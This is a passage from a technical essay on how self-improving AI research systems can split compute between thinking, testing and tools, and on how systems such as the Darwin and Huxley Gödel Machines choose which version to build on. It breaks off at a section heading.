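The order matters little in this example, but the reason for it is general. An improver never has to adopt a failure, so how far a payoff falls below *z* does not affect *z*. Weitzman concludes that options with a low probability and a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation". In his example, a research department considers a reliable technology and a long shot. If only one is developed, the reliable technology is worth 55.5 and the long shot 19.7. The department should still try the long shot first, although it costs more and takes longer.

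The rule assumes that only one option will be used in the end, so it suits a choice between rival designs, such as two optimisers, but not a system that can adopt twenty changes and add up their gains. In such a system, a second success still adds value after the first, and with a limited budget the natural ranking is by expected gain per unit of compute, *pR*/*c*. By that measure, the two options above tie at 5.

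The rule also assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking its prize, but a self-improving system can adopt a small change without testing it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that allowing this can change both the order of the tests and when to stop.

### When little budget is left

Exploration is worthwhile only if enough of the budget remains to use what it reveals. Suppose an agent's current version solves 60% of its tasks, a new version solves either 80% or 20% with equal odds, and ten tasks are enough to tell which. Trying the new version on ten tasks solves one fewer task on average than keeping the current version, because the new version's expected success rate is 50%. Half the time the new version turns out to be better, and the agent then gains an average of 0.2 solved tasks for each remaining task. With 100 tasks left at the start, the trial gains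 eight solved tasks on average. With 20 left it breaks even, and with 15 left it loses half a task.

Neither of the two rules for earning takes this into account. The *n* in the upper confidence bound counts the tests already done, and Thompson sampling uses only past successes and failures. As *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes, neither rule comes from dynamic programming, the standard method of finding the best decision at each step by working backwards from the end of a problem. An improver close to the end of its budget therefore needs another way to reduce exploration. Russo and colleagues report that an approximate version of Thompson sampling, which chooses among a small number of sampled models, behaves more greedily. It can do better over short periods, but it is more likely to settle too early on an inferior option.

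Weitzman's ranking is also unreliable under a hard limit on tests, because it assumes that Pandora can keep opening boxes for as long as she is willing to pay. If the safer option's chance of success rises from 50% to 60%, its *z* rises only to about 8.3, still far below the risky option's 40. But its expected payoff after the cost of the test is now 5, compared with 4 for the risky option. The improver should therefore test the safer option if it has only one test left, but start with the risky option if it has two. Weitzman notes that his rule does not determine which boxes to choose when Pandora can open only some of them, and that a binding time limit favours less risky options.

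With a smaller budget, successive halving has to start with fewer candidates. If an improver had 48 units instead of 384, it could not give 64 candidates one unit each, but it could start with eight candidates and give each of them two units in the first round.

### Testing in batches

The amount of compute that parallel testing wastes depends on the batch size. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of options like the risky one above, each taking 1 unit of compute to test and offering a 10% chance of a gain worth 50 units, and only one success is useful. An improver that tests them one at a time needs ten tests on average, for an average net gain of 40. If it has to choose a single batch in advance, the best size is 16, and the expected net gain falls to about 25. The best batch is this large because the improver can't run more tests if they all fail.

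Small batches lose much less. If the improver tests four options at a time and stops after the first batch with a success, it gains about 38 on average and needs about three rounds instead of ten. For a laboratory with idle machines and a deadline, the time saved is worth the smaller gain. Weitzman thought parallel search was very hard to model well. Calculations this simple work only because the options are identical and independent.

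The rules differ in how well they spread a batch of tests across options. The upper confidence bound picks the same option until a new result arrives, so 64 machines applying it at once would all test that option. One fix is to count tests in progress as if they had finished, which shrinks the bonus of an option that many machines are already testing. Thompson sampling doesn't need this fix, because each machine makes its own random draw. In the example with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, about 52 of the 64 machines would test the first option and about 12 the third. If the machines tested one after another, a few early failures might show that the third option was not worth 12 tests.

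The upper confidence bound's bonus for uncertainty can be far too large when many options are chosen together. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows 100 of 1,000 items at a time and learns which ones people click. Over 20,000 rounds, the standard upper confidence bound lost about 1,223 clicks compared with a perfect choice, while Thompson sampling lost about 72. The bound is calculated as if all 100 items could reach their most optimistic values at once, which almost never happens. Tuning the bonus to this problem reduced the loss to 115. With 50 items, shown ten at a time, the tuned bound did slightly better than Thompson sampling.

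Successive halving works well with batches because all the tests in a round can run at the same time. If the tests are benchmark problems, the improver can spread each candidate's problems over many machines, so 64 machines can finish the schedule in six units of time. A training run is harder to split. If each candidate has to stay on one machine, the same schedule takes 63 units of time, and only two of the 64 machines are in use in the final round.

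### Which assumptions self-improvement breaks

The upper confidence bound's guarantee holds only if average payoffs stay fixed. But in a self-improving system, adopting one change alters the value of others, so earlier test results go out of date.

One remedy is to give old results less weight over time. Russo and colleagues describe a version of Thompson sampling that moves every belief slightly back towards its starting point at each step. If it moves by 1% a step, a result keeps about 37% of its weight after 100 further tests. The improver keeps exploring because it always remains uncertain about the payoffs. The method works only if payoffs change slowly compared with the time it takes to find a good option. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues go further in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* and make no statistical assumptions about the payoffs. This caution slows learning when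 payoffs are in fact steady.

Self-improvement also causes a kind of change that is harder to handle, because it results from the improver's own choices. Jamieson and Talwalkar allow a candidate's score to follow almost any path, provided that it eventually settles and does not depend on what the improver tests. These assumptions are reasonable within one round of a loop, while the base version is fixed, but they fail across rounds because every adopted change gives the remaining candidates a new base.

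The options in a self-improving system are not independent either. Testing one edit to the optimiser also gives the improver information about similar edits. The guarantee in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* holds under some statistical dependence between payoffs, but the paper's rule still estimates each option's payoff separately. In Weitzman's Pandora problem, dependence makes the best strategy much more complicated. He suggests that a box whose prize helps predict the others should tend to be opened earlier, because opening it also provides information about them. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, finds that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning processes, so Weitzman's rule can still work when opening one box changes what the searcher expects from others.

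Thompson sampling handles related options more naturally, because the improver can hold beliefs about effects that different options share. Russo and colleagues describe a shop deciding which products to offer together. Each product has its own effect on demand and each pair has an interaction, like the *wᵢ* and *wᵢⱼ* of the training settings. In simulations with six products, Thompson sampling beat both a greedy rule and rules that explore at random. However, six products have only 15 pairs, compared with 190 for twenty training settings, and the model leaves out interactions among three or more products.

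The last assumption is a known list of options. The upper confidence bound rule, as described in Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, begins by testing every option once. For the million combinations of twenty settings, that first step alone would take a million tests. An improver can instead settle for any option in, say, the best 5%. A random sample of 64 options has a 96% chance of including at least one of these, although the tests still have to identify it. *Hyperband* (2016) builds on successive halving and has guarantees of this type even with far fewer tests than options.

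But each version that a self-improving system keeps can propose changes that no earlier version would have written, so the list of candidates isn't fixed. Weitzman says his model leaves out newly arising opportunities, and none of these rules counts the options a candidate opens up as part of its value. A system that ranked changes only by their own scores would still drop the stabilising method that makes larger training steps safe.

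## How should compute be split between thinking, testing and better research tools?

The rules so far assign the whole budget to tests. But an AI improver's thinking uses the same chips, and the improver can also put compute into research tools that reduce the compute later experiments need.

### Thinking against testing

A simple model treats progress as the square root of thinking times testing:

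*P* = √(*T* × *E*),

where *T* is the compute used for thinking and *E* is the compute used for experiments. With 100 units, an even split gives √(50 × 50) = 50. Putting 80 units into thinking and 20 into testing gives 40, and a 95/5 split gives about 22. Small errors matter much less, since a 60/40 split still gives 49. An improver therefore needs only a rough idea of the best split, but it loses a lot if one use crowds out the other.

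The even split is best here only because the formula gives thinking and testing equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues show more generally that when a laboratory minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Suppose 1% more thinking raises progress by 0.2% and 1% more testing raises it by 0.8%. The best split is then 20% thinking and 80% testing, which gives about 61, while an even split still gives 50.

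In this kind of model, a better improver doesn't change the best split. If a new version does twice as much useful thinking per unit of compute, progress under an even split rises from 50 to about 71, and progress under every other split rises by the same proportion. If thinking is a poorer substitute for testing than the formula assumes, more compute should go to tests as thinking becomes more efficient. In the extreme case, where thinking can't substitute for testing at all, a shortage of tests limits progress no matter how much thinking the system does.

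### What laboratories spend on thinking

There is little evidence on how close laboratories are to the best split. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a shift in a company's compute towards internal inference could be a sign that AI is doing more of the research.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a family of models, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI hasn't published the share itself. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could now be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to most of the total.

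OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At the H100 rental price of $2 an hour, $600 would pay for 300 GPU-hours, enough for 3,600 of the five-minute training runs in Karpathy's project. The inference probably displaces fewer runs than that, because OpenAI values it at the prices it charges customers. Still, $600 a day would pay for many small experiments, though almost none of a large training run.

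Compute can also be moved quickly between experiments on different models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI doesn't report how much compute moved between experiments and inference.

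### Whether more thinking saves tests

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures what extra thinking adds when the testing budget stays fixed. One model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours of experiments on one H100, and the first model's thinking doesn't count against that limit. The paper reports results as a *compute multiplier*, where 2 means that the model reached a given score with half the experimental compute that the best human expert needed.

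Anthropic's Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a Super-Think setting, which required the model to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. On the six tasks in this comparison, Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary maximum effort. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so Super-Think may not have improved efficiency.

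In Super-Think, the model proposed about 23 experiments per run and cancelled 3.4 of them, compared with about 22 proposed and 1.25 cancelled at ordinary maximum effort. It often wrote down numerical predictions before a test and listed the conditions under which it would stop one early. Both habits can save compute, because an improver can skip an experiment if it can predict the result accurately, and it can stop a bad run sooner if it has decided in advance what counts as failure.

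Super-Think also raised the total cost of a run by 53%. A run cost about $400, which is 42% more than the $282 average for the newer Opus 5.5, so the extra thinking cost roughly $140. A 38% gain is equivalent to about 15 more hours on one H100, which would cost about $38 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. For experiments this small, more testing would have been cheaper than more thinking, but slower, because the extra hours have to run one after another.

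Extra thinking becomes more valuable as experiments get larger. If every experiment needed 100 GPUs and the extra thinking still gave a 38% gain, the same $140 would save about $3,800 of testing. A self-improving system should therefore use the most compute for thinking before its largest experiments.

### When to make experiments cheaper first

Faster training code is an example of a tool that makes later experiments cheaper. Suppose *B* units of budget remain, the tool costs *s* units to build, and it makes each unit after that go further by a fraction *g*. Without the tool, the improver can do *B* units of testing. With it, the improver can do the equivalent of (*B* − *s*)(1 + *g*). The tool pays when

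(*B* − *s*)(1 + *g*) > *B*,

which rearranges to

*s* < *B* · *g* / (1 + *g*).

If *g* is 25%, the limit is a fifth of the remaining budget, or 20 units when 100 remain and 4 units when 20 remain. It is therefore better to build tools early, since a tool that takes 10 units to build would raise the effective amount of testing from 100 units to 112.5 but lower it from 20 units to 12.5.

Gains from several tools can compound. If the improver could build many tools that each cost 10 units and each added 25%, it should build five. That would use half of its 100 units, and the other 50 would do the work of about 153. A sixth tool would only break even.

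Real tools rarely offer the same gain repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues note that some parts of a system are already close to a limit. If a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, already runs at 50% efficiency, its speed can at most double. They also note that speeding up one step leaves the rest of the work as slow as before. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, made a key kernel for training Gemini models 23% faster. If a kernel like that took up a fifth of an experiment's running time, the whole experiment would run only about 4% faster. It would then be worth using less than 4% of the remaining compute budget to get that speedup, compared with about 19% if the whole experiment ran 23% faster.

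A small gain can still justify a large expense if it applies to enough compute. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which Cunningham and Shetty say recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. A company that expected to spend $10 billion on compute could pay up to about $70 million for a gain of that size. The amount worth paying depends on all the compute the tool will be used on, so a tool that the next model makes obsolete has to recover its cost sooner.

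Some tools reduce the compute needed for only thinking or only testing. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest GPT‑5.6 model, autonomously made several improvements to its own inference, which reduces the compute needed for thinking. In the square-root model, a 25% gain in just one of the two activities is worth at most 10.6 units out of 100, compared with 20 for the same gain in both, because only half of the budget benefits.

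The improver also can't be sure that a tool will work. If a tool has an even chance of adding 25% and otherwise adds nothing, the expected gain is 12.5%, and the limit falls to about 11 units out of 100. The predictor that Darzi and colleagues built used 83% of the evaluations, so each remaining evaluation had to be worth 5.8 times as much as before for the predictor to break even.

### When an old idea deserves another test

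A better improver also changes the value of ideas it has already tried. A test can fail because the idea is bad or because the improver carried it out badly, and a stronger improver is less likely to carry it out badly.

Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and the improver can make a good idea work 30% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the idea is good is still 41%. Another attempt by the same improver would succeed about 12% of the time. But if a new version of the improver can make good ideas work 90% of the time, an attempt by that version would succeed about 37% of the time, which may well justify another test.

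A second test is much less likely to succeed if the first improver was already skilled. If it could make good ideas work 90% of the time, one failure would lower the chance that an idea is good to 9%, and a second test would succeed only about 8% of the time. After an upgrade, the improver should therefore first return to ideas that failed in ways its predecessor couldn't fix. This requires records of why each attempt failed as well as its score.

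Retesting everything is affordable only when tests are small. Rerunning every change that Karpathy's agent dropped would cost about $110. A laboratory could do that after every new model, but it could not afford to repeat all of its large training runs.

The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar pattern in AI work on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI tools had by then helped solve about fifty of them, and around six hundred remained. Cunningham and Shetty quote him as expecting people to try again after the next big advance in models and solve a few more.

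### The apple-picking model

In its full form, Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model concerns a laboratory that can pay for either AI agents or human researchers. Agents pick cheaply but reach only the share *λ* of the apples, or possible improvements, while people can reach them all. Let *x*_A and *x*_H be the amounts spent on agents and people, and *r*_A and *r*_H the rates at which that spending finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

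*λe*^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*r*_H*x*_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

The laboratory should start with agents if *λr*_A is greater than *r*_H, meaning that the first unit of spending finds more when it goes to agents. As the low apples run out, the return on agents falls. The laboratory should switch to people when another unit would find the same amount either way:

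*λr*_A*e*^(−*r*_A*x*_A) = *r*_H[*λe*^(−*r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − *λ*)].

Solving for *x*_A gives the most that it should spend on agents:

*x̄*_A = (1/*r*_A) · ln[*λ*(*r*_A − *r*_H) / ((1 − *λ*)*r*_H)].

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a laboratory with ten times the money should spend the same amount on agents and the rest on people.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and search five times as fast as people for the same money, so *λ* = 0.6, *r*_A = 5 and *r*_H = 1. The threshold is ln(6)/5, or about 0.36 units. By then the agents have found half of all the improvements, and they can reach only a fifth of the other half. People would have needed about 0.69 units to find as many.

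At this point, agents working alone would still have found more improvements than people working alone. People would catch up only at about 0.90 units, when both would have found 59% of the improvements. But spending 0.36 units on agents and the other 0.54 on people would find about 71%. The right time to switch depends on whether agents or people would find more with the next unit, and comparing their totals would make the switch far too late.

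METR (2026) proposes measuring the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. This budget includes spending on tokens and experiments as well as labour. In the nanoGPT speedrun, METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labour, so the two AI contributions of about 1% each would be worth around $2,500 each. The Decoder notes that the paper doesn't cover Fable 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out after the models it tested.

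With newer models, the horizon can lie outside the range of a test. On four *TasteVal* tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts at lower cost, so there was no crossing to measure, though people might still overtake it on larger budgets. The model's prediction that agents soon run out of improvements may also be less accurate than it was. In the last 10 of the 40 GPU-hours, 21% of runs with GPT-5 improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

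### One-time jumps

In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress that soon runs out. Suppose that after the agents in the example hit their threshold, a new model arrives that can reach 80% of the improvements. The laboratory should spend another 0.36 units on agents, which cuts the share of improvements left to find from 50% to 25%. Spending the same amount on the old model would have cut it only to about 42%.

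Between these bursts, people still make a constant fraction of the remaining discoveries for each unit spent. The agents have advanced the laboratory's work without making its researchers any faster. In most economic models of AI research, by contrast, a better AI system permanently raises the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smoother in practice because new models arrive often, AI also assists human researchers, and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

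An agent's measured ability also depends on the code it starts with. It will find a lot to improve in code that only people have optimised, but much less in code that another agent has already searched, so Cunningham and Shetty warn that two agents are not worth two people. They estimate that an agent in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same note they estimate around a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

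A second version of the model lets the agents work on AI itself, so that the improvements they find increase their own reach. Once there are enough improvements to build a useful agent, each further improvement adds *β* to the agents' reach. Each unit of added reach contains *f* new improvements, so progress sustains itself without people when *fβ* is greater than 1. Ten improvements lead to twelve more and then about fourteen if *fβ* = 1.2, but to eight and then about six if *fβ* = 0.8. Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured *f* or *β*.

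### What the model leaves out

Some evidence supports the assumption that agents either do a task cheaply or cannot do it at all. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, finds relatively few tasks that an agent can do only at a higher cost than a person. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as humans on tasks long enough that the models succeed half the time. The ratio is almost the same in *TasteVal*, where a run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

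The model also assumes that searchers find improvements at random. Real researchers can search where they expect to find them, and Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how much this would change the results.

A more serious omission for a system with limited chips is experimental compute, since the model assumes that progress depends only on thinking. Suppose a person's thinking takes 1 unit per idea and an agent's takes 0.2, the fivefold advantage in the example. If every idea also needs a test that takes 1 unit, the totals are 2 units and 1.2 units, and the agent's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.7. Agents can reach only 60% of the improvements, which is just enough to cancel this smaller advantage, so the threshold for spending on them falls from 0.36 units to zero.

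The omission hardly matters in *TasteVal*, because a full 40 hours on one H100 costs $100, about 1% of the cost of a human expert's run. But at the scale of a large training run, the test can cost far more than the thinking, whether a person or an agent does the thinking.

The same reasoning applies to a fully automated system that must choose between a cheaper model and a stronger one. OpenAI charges five times as much per token for GPT‑5.6 Sol as for Luna, the smallest model in the family. Suppose Luna could find 60% of what Sol can and used as many tokens per idea. The system should then start with Luna if tests cost almost nothing, but use Sol from the start if each test costs at least as much as Sol's thinking.

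## Which version should the system build on next?

Some loops, such as Karpathy's autoresearch, keep one current version and build every change on it. Many self-improving coding agents instead keep a collection of past versions and can return to any of them, so they have to decide which one to build on next. The choice matters because the chosen version both supplies the code to be edited and does the editing.

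### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent and grows an archive of its descendants. To make a new version, it picks a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and describes one improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. Zhang and colleagues ran this process 80 times on each benchmark.

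Each new version first gets 10 problems, to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a version that passes gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 problems and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140. Only 51% of the new versions could still edit code. The system keeps all of these in the archive, however low their scores, and discards the rest.

The system picks parents at random, giving each version the weight

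*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of problems the version solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours versions that the system has rarely extended. A version that solves 50% of its problems and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A version that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. Even a childless version that solves only 20% gets 0.05.

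Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants. One keeps no archive and always extends the latest version that can still edit code. Another always extends the version with the highest score. In the third, the original agent writes every edit, so the editor never improves. The table gives the score of the best agent each one found. The Polyglot scores come from 50 problems.

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
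|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always extends the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 problems, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%.

The variant without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline because it has to build on its latest version even when an earlier one was much better. Its failure shows that a loop needs some way to return to earlier versions. The variant that always extends the best version can do this, so it is a better test of whether exploring weaker versions helps. That variant finished about ten percentage points behind on SWE-bench and eight behind on Polyglot, where eight points is only four problems.

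The *lineage* of the best agent on SWE-bench, the chain of versions leading to it, includes two versions that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A system that only extended its top scorer would probably have abandoned that lineage. One or both of these drops may be measurement error, since a score of 40% on 60 problems has a standard error of about six points. That uncertainty is also a reason to keep a version after one low score.

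### Why a good score can be a poor guide

The Darwin Gödel Machine still favours high-scoring versions, on the assumption that a better coder is also a better self-improver. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption often fails. A high-scoring version may have descendants that never get better, while a weaker one may start a line of improvements.

They measure a version's potential by its *clade*, which is the version together with all its descendants. A version *a* is worth

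CMP(*a*) = 𝔼[max *U*(*a′*)],

where *U* is the true success rate and the maximum is over every version *a′* that the clade will contain when the budget runs out. CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. By this measure, a mediocre version that leads to an excellent one is itself excellent.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, an improver that knew every version's CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that only the final version matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no budget, and every self-modification uses the same amount of budget. Real systems can only estimate CMP, so the proof is a reason to aim for high CMP but doesn't guarantee the result.

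To check how well scores predict potential, Wang and colleagues compared each version's score in finished searches with that of its best descendant. The score used by the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench problems and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Their own estimate, which pools results from across the clade, reached 0.78 and 0.63. For this test they left out the version's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict.

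These correlations weight each version by the number of tests behind its estimate. Without the weights, the advantage shrinks on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.41) and grows on Polyglot (0.87 against 0.36). Noise may also explain part of the gap. A score from a few dozen problems would predict poorly even if true ability predicted well, and a clade estimate usually rests on more tests.

*Hyperagents* (2026) points to another weakness in the same assumption. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure designed by people writes the instructions for each improvement, so better coding can only help the system carry out those instructions. The system in *Hyperagents* can also edit that procedure.

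### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses

The Huxley-Gödel Machine treats creating a version and testing one as separate steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine always tests a new version right after creating it, so a version that fails nine problems in a row can go on using up tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop after any single problem. It repeats the following procedure until the budget runs out:

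1. It counts the test evaluations so far, *N*, and the versions in the archive. If *N*^0.6 is at least the number of versions, it creates a new version. Otherwise it tests an existing one.
2. To create a version, it adds up the successes and failures in each version's clade. It then uses Thompson sampling on these clade records to pick the version to extend.
3. To test a version, it uses Thompson sampling on the versions' own records and gives the winner one more problem.
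4. It adds the result to the record of that version and to the clade records of all its ancestors.

The exponent of 0.6 makes the archive grow more slowly than the number of tests. The rule allows about 16 versions after 100 tests, 55 after 800 and 220 after 8,000. The average number of tests per version therefore rises from about 6 to 15 and then 36.

Unlike basic Thompson sampling, the system also explores less as its budget runs down. For a clade with *s* successes and *f* failures, it draws a success rate from a beta distribution with parameters *τ*(1 + *s*) and *τ*(1 + *f*), where *τ* is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. With half the budget left, *τ* is 2, and the system acts as if it had twice as much evidence.

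At the end, the system returns the version with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, which is the 1st percentile of the system's belief about that rate. A version that solved 9 of 10 problems gets about 0.53 and one that solved 48 of 60 gets about 0.66, so the system would return the second despite its lower average.

### A choice between two clades

Suppose the system has to choose between extending version A and version B, whose clades have these records:

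| Version | Solved by the version itself | Solved by its descendants | Solved by the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 30 of 60 |
| B | 9 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 36 of 60 |

A is the better coder so far, with a score of 60% to B's 45%. Thompson sampling on the versions' own records would pick A about 82% of the time. But A's descendants have done worse than A, and B's have done better than B, so the estimate is 0.50 (30/60) for clade A and 0.60 (36/60) for clade B.

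If nearly all of the budget remains, *τ* is close to 1 and the draws come from beta distributions with parameters (31, 31) and (37, 25). B wins about 86% of the time. With the same records, B would win about 94% of the time if half the budget remained, and almost always if a tenth remained.

The estimate averages over the clade, but CMP depends on the clade's best version. Suppose one version in a clade solves 80% of its problems and three others solve 30%. If each gets 20 tests, the clade passes 34 of 80, or about 43%, and scores lower than a clade where every version solves half. The system reduces this error by giving more tests to versions that do well. If the strong version gets 60 tests and the others get 10 each, the clade passes 57 of 90, or 63%.

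### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent, the same language models, and up to 800 test evaluations each. One of them, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always extends its best version.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 problems | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
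| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored highest on both benchmarks, but only by small margins. On SWE-bench, it solved 34 of the 60 problems and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. On Polyglot, the reported percentages match 18 and 16 of 59 problems solved, so the difference there may also be only two problems. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs.

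The difference in computing time is much larger. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.4 times as many CPU-hours as the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot. Part of this difference comes from scheduling, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new step whenever a processor becomes free, whereas the other systems wait for a batch of tests to finish. A Darwin Gödel Machine with the same scheduling might close some of the gap.

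The limit of 800 evaluations also doesn't count the compute used to write new versions. Under its rule, the Huxley-Gödel Machine can write about 55 versions within that limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine would write only about 22 if half of them worked, as in the original experiments, because it runs at least 60 tests on each working version. The Huxley-Gödel Machine may therefore have won partly because it used more uncounted compute to write more versions.

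These experiments cost about $5,000 in total, far less than a single SWE-bench run in the original Darwin Gödel Machine paper. Wang and colleagues chose cheaper language models for every system they tested, so we can learn little about the methods from this difference.

A longer run used 8,000 evaluations on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose problems people have checked are solvable, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of problems from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. That is a gain of about five points, compared with about eight on SWE-bench Verified.

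### Learning from several attempts at once

The 2026 systems change different parts of this procedure. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing a version but changes the information that version gets when it edits itself. Earlier systems give a version one failed attempt at one problem. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also give it two of its own attempts at different problems, or an attempt at the same problem by a version from another lineage. These attempts come from tests the search has already run, so comparing them requires no extra evaluations.

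*Mendel Gödel Machine* explains the benefit with a model in which an agent has many small abilities, some of them faulty, and solving each problem requires several of them. Suppose an agent fails a problem that requires ten abilities, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks one of the ten at random to repair has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If the agent also fails a second problem because of the same fault, and the two problems share only three abilities, the editor can pick from those three, and its chance rises to one in three.

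In simulations where every method had the same total budget and edits used equal amounts of it, the new method beat the search rules of both earlier machines whenever comparisons made a successful repair more likely. But the researchers chose how much more likely, so the simulations can't show how much comparisons help real agents.

On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. This gain is far larger than either earlier machine's, but the newer model also started from a much higher score. The before-and-after scores don't show how much of the gain came from comparing attempts and how much came from a more capable editor.

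The system also tests versions more often on problems that some version has already failed. Two versions are then more likely to have tried the same problem, so lineages can be compared more often. This practice may also make later versions look worse than they are, because they face more of the hard problems as the pool of known failures grows.

### Ranking versions by reading their code

Testing is the most expensive step in these searches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of writing a new version at $0.12 and the cost of testing it on 50 Polyglot problems at $6. Its system, SIFT, therefore uses a language model to judge each new version before the tests finish. The model reads the code of two versions and picks the better one, without seeing any test results. Ten of these comparisons, at about $0.04 each, cost 14 times less than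 the full test and use about 60 times less CPU time.

A new version faces up to ten of the strongest existing versions. SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version *i* a strength *θᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *θᵢ* / (*θᵢ* + *θⱼ*).

A version with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The model fits the strengths to all the comparisons at once, so a few inconsistent judgments have little effect.

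SIFT then picks a parent with a probability proportional to

exp(−*αr*_b − *βr*_a − *η* ln(1 + *v*)),

where *r*_b is the version's rank according to the judge, *r*_a is its rank by test score, and *v* is the number of times SIFT has already extended it. The constants *α*, *β* and *η* set how much each part counts. If *η* is 1, the last part works like the Darwin Gödel Machine's preference for versions with few children. A version that is still waiting for its test borrows its parent's score, so the search can build on it at once if the judge likes it.

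Using the same language models as Wang and colleagues, SIFT reached 31.1% on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours, for about $34. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours, so SIFT took clearly less time, but the scores are too close to show which system is better. The budgets also match only roughly, because Fu and colleagues limited SIFT to 30 new versions as a substitute for 800 evaluations, and testing all 30 in full would take about 1,600.

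SIFT reached 35.1% for about $150 when it began with the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the problems. Three more runs finished between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the 30.7% that Zhang and colleagues reported after 80 versions. However, Fu and colleagues had to use a newer model to write the edits because the original was no longer available.

Fu and colleagues also criticise the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing its versions on randomly chosen problems, since a version can look strong just because it got easy ones. SIFT gives every version the same 50 problems. Wang and colleagues noticed a related fault in their own system. Easy problems finish sooner, so many versions seemed to succeed on their first ten tests, and the effect faded only after about 50. With 800 evaluations spread over 55 versions, most versions would never get that many.

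### Exploring less as the budget runs out

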